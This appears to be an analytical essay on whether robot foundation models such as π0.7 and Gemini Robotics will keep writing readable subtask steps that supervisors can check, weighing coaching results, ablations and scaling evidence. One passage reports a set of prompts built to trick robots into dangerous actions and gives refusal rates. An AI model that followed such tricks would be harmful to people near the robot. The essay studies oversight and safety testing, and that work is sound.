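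Both tests are relevant to whether a supervisor can redirect a robot with words. Corrections often contradict a strong habit, which makes them harder to follow than commands that agree with it. π0.7 improved on its predecessors here, but the microwave test shows that correct words may still not produce the right arm movement.

A person could also check the goal image, which shows where the gripper should be, unlike a sentence about a fridge door. A program checking the image would need to understand images, however. Goal images also take more computing power to generate than text. Generating a set takes 1.25 seconds on four H100 chips, and the system does this every four seconds or when the subtask changes. The arm keeps using the previous set until the new one is ready.

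### Metadata and the value of mixed data

The metadata lets π0.7 learn from bad demonstrations. Its training data includes failures, slow attempts and recordings of robots run by earlier models. Labels give each recording's length, its quality on a scale from 1 to 5, and whether the robot made a mistake in a given part of it. Without these labels, the model would learn to imitate the bad attempts along with the good ones.

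On the robot, the developers always ask for quality 5 and no mistakes, and for a speed near that of the fastest recordings. For difficult manual tasks they can strengthen the request. In simplified form, the action expert then follows

direction with metadata + β × (direction with metadata − direction without metadata)

with β between 1.3 and 2.2. This pushes the movement further towards whatever distinguishes good recordings from poor ones.

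Ai and colleagues compared the full π0.7 with two ablated versions on laundry, espresso making and box building. One version omitted the metadata, and the other trained without the recordings of earlier models. They report that the full model did significantly better than both on all the tasks, with the clearest difference in successful completions per hour.

These labels are text, but they aren't reasoning. They stay the same throughout a task, and a supervisor who reads "quality 5" learns nothing about what the robot will do next. So a large part of π0.7's gain from its longer prompt came from text that gives a supervisor nothing to check.

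The team also varied the amount of data. They ranked human demonstrations of folding T-shirts and shorts by quality and speed, then trained new models on the best 30%, 50%, 80% and all of them, each with and without metadata. With metadata, performance kept rising as the data grew, even though its average quality fell, but without it, adding the poorer demonstrations could make the robot perform worse.

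The π0.7 test suggests another explanation for one of the ERVLA results, in which a model that wrote reasoning before its action tokens got worse as its developers added datasets. The added recordings may have varied in quality in ways the model couldn't detect. If so, writing the reasoning would explain less of the decline than it seemed to. But the π0.7 test covers only one laundry task, and nobody has repeated the ERVLA experiment with quality labels.

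In a further comparison, 20% of the robot data was removed, either at random or by choosing the recordings with the most varied tasks. Removing the varied recordings hurt performance much more than random removal on short tasks the robot had not practised. The variety of the data therefore mattered for new tasks, as well as its amount.

The π0.7 paper tests the run-time effect of goal images and the effect of metadata, but it does not ablate the subtask alone. The size of the subtask's run-time effect in Physical Intelligence's newest named model is therefore unknown. Measuring it would not require new training, because π0.7 can already act without a subtask. Its developers could give it the same chores with the high-level policy switched on and off.

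### Coaching a robot through an unfamiliar task

The best evidence that π0.7 still needs language comes from tasks it had not learned. Ai and colleagues tested it on loading a sweet potato into an air fryer, emptying an air fryer and toasting a bagel. Their robot data contained no recordings of these tasks, although human videos and outside datasets showed similar appliances. Such tasks take up to five minutes, and the researchers write that simply asking the model to do one would not work.

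A person therefore coached the robot one short command at a time: grasp the handle with the left hand, open the air fryer, pick up the sweet potato, put it in, close the air fryer. π0.7 did far better with this coaching than π0.5 and π0.6, which often failed to follow the commands. Goal images improved its results further.

The wording of the task also mattered. Clubic's *Cette IA permettrait aux robots d'exécuter des tâches qu’ils n’ont jamais apprises* reports that the robot failed repeatedly with one phrasing and completed the task with a more detailed one. Ashwin Balakrishna, a π0.7 researcher, described this as gradually adjusting the instructions, which raised the success rate without changing the model or its data.

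The coach knows how an air fryer works, so coaching alone doesn't show that text written by a robot is useful. In the next, more informative experiment, the developers trained the high-level policy on the recorded commands, without recording new movements by remote control, and let it replace the coach. The robot did roughly as well on its own as with a live coach on five tasks, including the three above.

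Readable subtasks also have a use that has little to do with supervision. They let a company teach a robot a new sequence by talking to it, provided the robot already has the individual skills. If the VLA accepted only the name of the whole task, the company would have to collect demonstrations instead.

Ai and colleagues give no score for the uncoached robot on these tasks, so the size of the benefit of coaching is unclear. They also say they can't be certain which tasks are new in such a large dataset, and Clubic notes that there is no common method for checking the results independently. Success rates were 60–80% on unseen tasks or unseen combinations of task and robot, compared with more than 90% on many familiar tasks.

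Language has therefore become one of several inputs to π0.7. A short instruction may be enough for a familiar task, but a long, unfamiliar one still seems to need somebody or something to spell out the steps.

### The case that readable steps will last

If that pattern holds, larger datasets won't make subtasks obsolete, because people will keep asking robots to do things the data doesn't cover. Better training may even make written steps more useful. π0.5 and π0.6 could do little with a coach's commands, but the newer model could follow them. Wu and colleagues reached a similar view from simulated long tasks, where writing out reasoning added a benefit beyond that of training on it.

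Language also connects robot data with other data. Black and colleagues tested π0.5 by asking a robot to put particular objects in a drawer, using kinds of object that the robot data didn't include. With web images and text in its training, the robot followed the request 94% of the time and completed the task 94% of the time. Without them, those rates fell to 80% and 74%. Training on language helped with unfamiliar objects, but the result doesn't show that the robot must write text while it works, because the request already named the object.

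Developers who use goal images still need text to generate them. Ai and colleagues trained the world model on video segments with especially good subtask labels, and found that label quality strongly affected the images. A developer who has paid for the labels, and needs subtasks at run time to generate the images, saves little by hiding the subtasks from users.

Readable steps also help developers find faults. Google DeepMind could sort its robots' failures into bad plans and bad movements only because it could read the planner's instructions. When a single network maps a request to movements, an engineer who sees the robot reach for the wrong cup can't easily tell whether it misunderstood the request or misjudged where the right cup was.

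Written reasoning doesn't have to slow the robot much. The π0.7 controller takes 38 to 127 milliseconds to produce a chunk of 50 actions, and the robot carries out 15 or 25 of them before it gets a new chunk. At 50 commands a second, that is 0.3 or 0.5 seconds of movement. The high-level policy writes subtasks in a separate process, and the controller uses the latest one available, so the arm doesn't have to pause.

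### The case that they will fade

However, training can provide much of the benefit without run-time reasoning, as it did in the tests of π0.5 and in Chen and colleagues' simulations. ERVLA's developers go further, arguing that generating text at run time scales poorly.

In their experiments, the gain from the full set of reasoning fields fell by at least half after pre-training on a larger robot dataset. This compares only two amounts of data, on simulated tasks, and the gain combines training and run-time effects. But the drop is what we would expect if models gradually learn from the movements in the data what they used to get from the reasoning text.

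The way Physical Intelligence trains its models could have the same effect. π0.7 learned from recordings of earlier models, including specialists trained by reinforcement learning, and matched those specialists on several difficult tasks. A developer could do the same with coached tasks. Once the robot has loaded an air fryer successfully a few hundred times, the developer could train the next model on those recordings with just the instruction "cook the sweet potato". That model might then need no steps for the task. Ai and colleagues excluded the robot's own runs on their generalization tests from training, so we can't tell from π0.7 whether this works.

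If it does, robots would gradually write fewer readable steps for familiar tasks but keep writing them for new ones. A robot that has worked in the same kitchen for a year might write very little until somebody buys an unfamiliar appliance. This is better for a supervisor than losing the text entirely, but there would be none for most of the robot's working hours.

Latent reasoning of the kind Huang and colleagues developed could replace text even where intermediate steps remain useful, because it is much faster. But a developer who wants people to teach and redirect the robot still needs a controller that accepts words, whatever form its internal reasoning takes.

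These researchers mostly argue for particular training methods and don't predict what companies will sell. Researchers can also believe in scale and still keep language. In Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task*, Karol Hausman of Physical Intelligence describes the company's work so far as finding building blocks that show how robot models could scale. He also co-wrote the paper on π0.7, a model that keeps subtasks in its prompt.

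### The scaling experiment that would decide between them

Both cases make a prediction about the run-time effect as models and datasets grow. With N for the number of parameters and D for the amount of robot data, that effect is

R(N, D) = S(1,1; N, D) − S(1,0; N, D)

If developers are going to drop readable reasoning, R should approach zero as N and D increase. If they are going to keep it, R should stay clearly above zero, at least on long or unfamiliar tasks.

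None of the scaling experiments on π0.5, π0.7 or ERVLA measures R at more than one size. Black and colleagues increased the number of homes and other environments in π0.5's training, and found that with about 100, the robot did nearly as well as one trained in the test environment itself. They didn't repeat the series with subtasks switched off. The π0.7 team varied data with and without metadata. ERVLA's developers compared two series that differed in much more than run-time text. When they tried backbones of different sizes, each comparison changed both the training and the writing.

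The evidence reviewed here doesn't test whether scale will make readable reasoning redundant. The release histories can't settle the question, because each new model changed its data, size and architecture at once.

A proper test on real robots would take thousands of trials. Suppose a developer trains one model on a small dataset and another on a large one, both with reasoning dropout, and tests each with and without reasoning text. If the success rate is around 80%, estimating the change in R to within 5 percentage points takes nearly 1,000 trials in each of the four conditions. Simulation could provide that many, provided the tasks are long and varied enough for the text to matter.

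### What would justify a small loss in performance

A developer might keep readable text even if R turned out slightly negative, provided the text had other benefits. Google DeepMind has listed transparency as a benefit since version 1.5, and it recommends redirecting robots in plain language for volatile and hazardous environments. Physical Intelligence gives cheaper teaching as its reason. These are the companies' own accounts, and neither company reports that customers asked for the text or would pay more for it.

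Safety gives developers a reason to keep a planner. Parada reports that ER 2 can detect people nearby and bring the robot to a safe stop, which she calls a key requirement in safety standards for robots working alongside people. A new benchmark measures whether the planner refuses unsafe actions and asks for human help when it is uncertain. With 2.5, Google DeepMind released 1,500 prompts designed to trick a robot into doing something dangerous. According to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots*, a system using the Gemini 4 Argon model resisted 98.8% of such attempts, compared with 73.5% for ER 2.

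However, a planner can stop a robot or refuse a request without writing a readable plan. The requirement Parada mentions is about stopping near people, and neither she nor Ai and colleagues cite liability or a legal duty to record reasoning as a reason for writing text.

The way companies sell their models may also limit who sees the reasoning. In *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026), Physical Intelligence announced a service that lets customers upload their own data, fine-tune a model on the company's computers and send it requests over the internet. Understanding Robots' *Why the emergence of robotics APIs is a big deal* predicts that such services will take in photos and sensor data and return a list of actions. If a service returns only actions, customers can't check the subtasks, even when the model writes them. Returning the text as well would be technically simple, and customers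 who need to supervise robots could ask for it.

Whether developers would accept a loss in performance probably depends on the job. UA.News reports that humanoid robots running Gemini Robotics 2.5 assembled car parts at several Mercedes-Benz factories with a 96% success rate. Kanishka Rao of Google DeepMind said the remaining 4% gap would be hard to close. Parada said developers must choose between maximum accuracy in specific scenarios and a broad range of tasks.

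Suppose that writing text lowers success by d, and that a supervisor who reads it prevents a share q of the remaining failures. With p for the success rate without text, the text pays for itself when

q > d / (1 − p + d)

If the factory's success rate fell by one percentage point from 96%, the supervisor would have to prevent one failure in five to make up for the loss. For a household robot that succeeds at 70% of unfamiliar tasks, preventing about one failure in thirty would make up for a drop of the same size.
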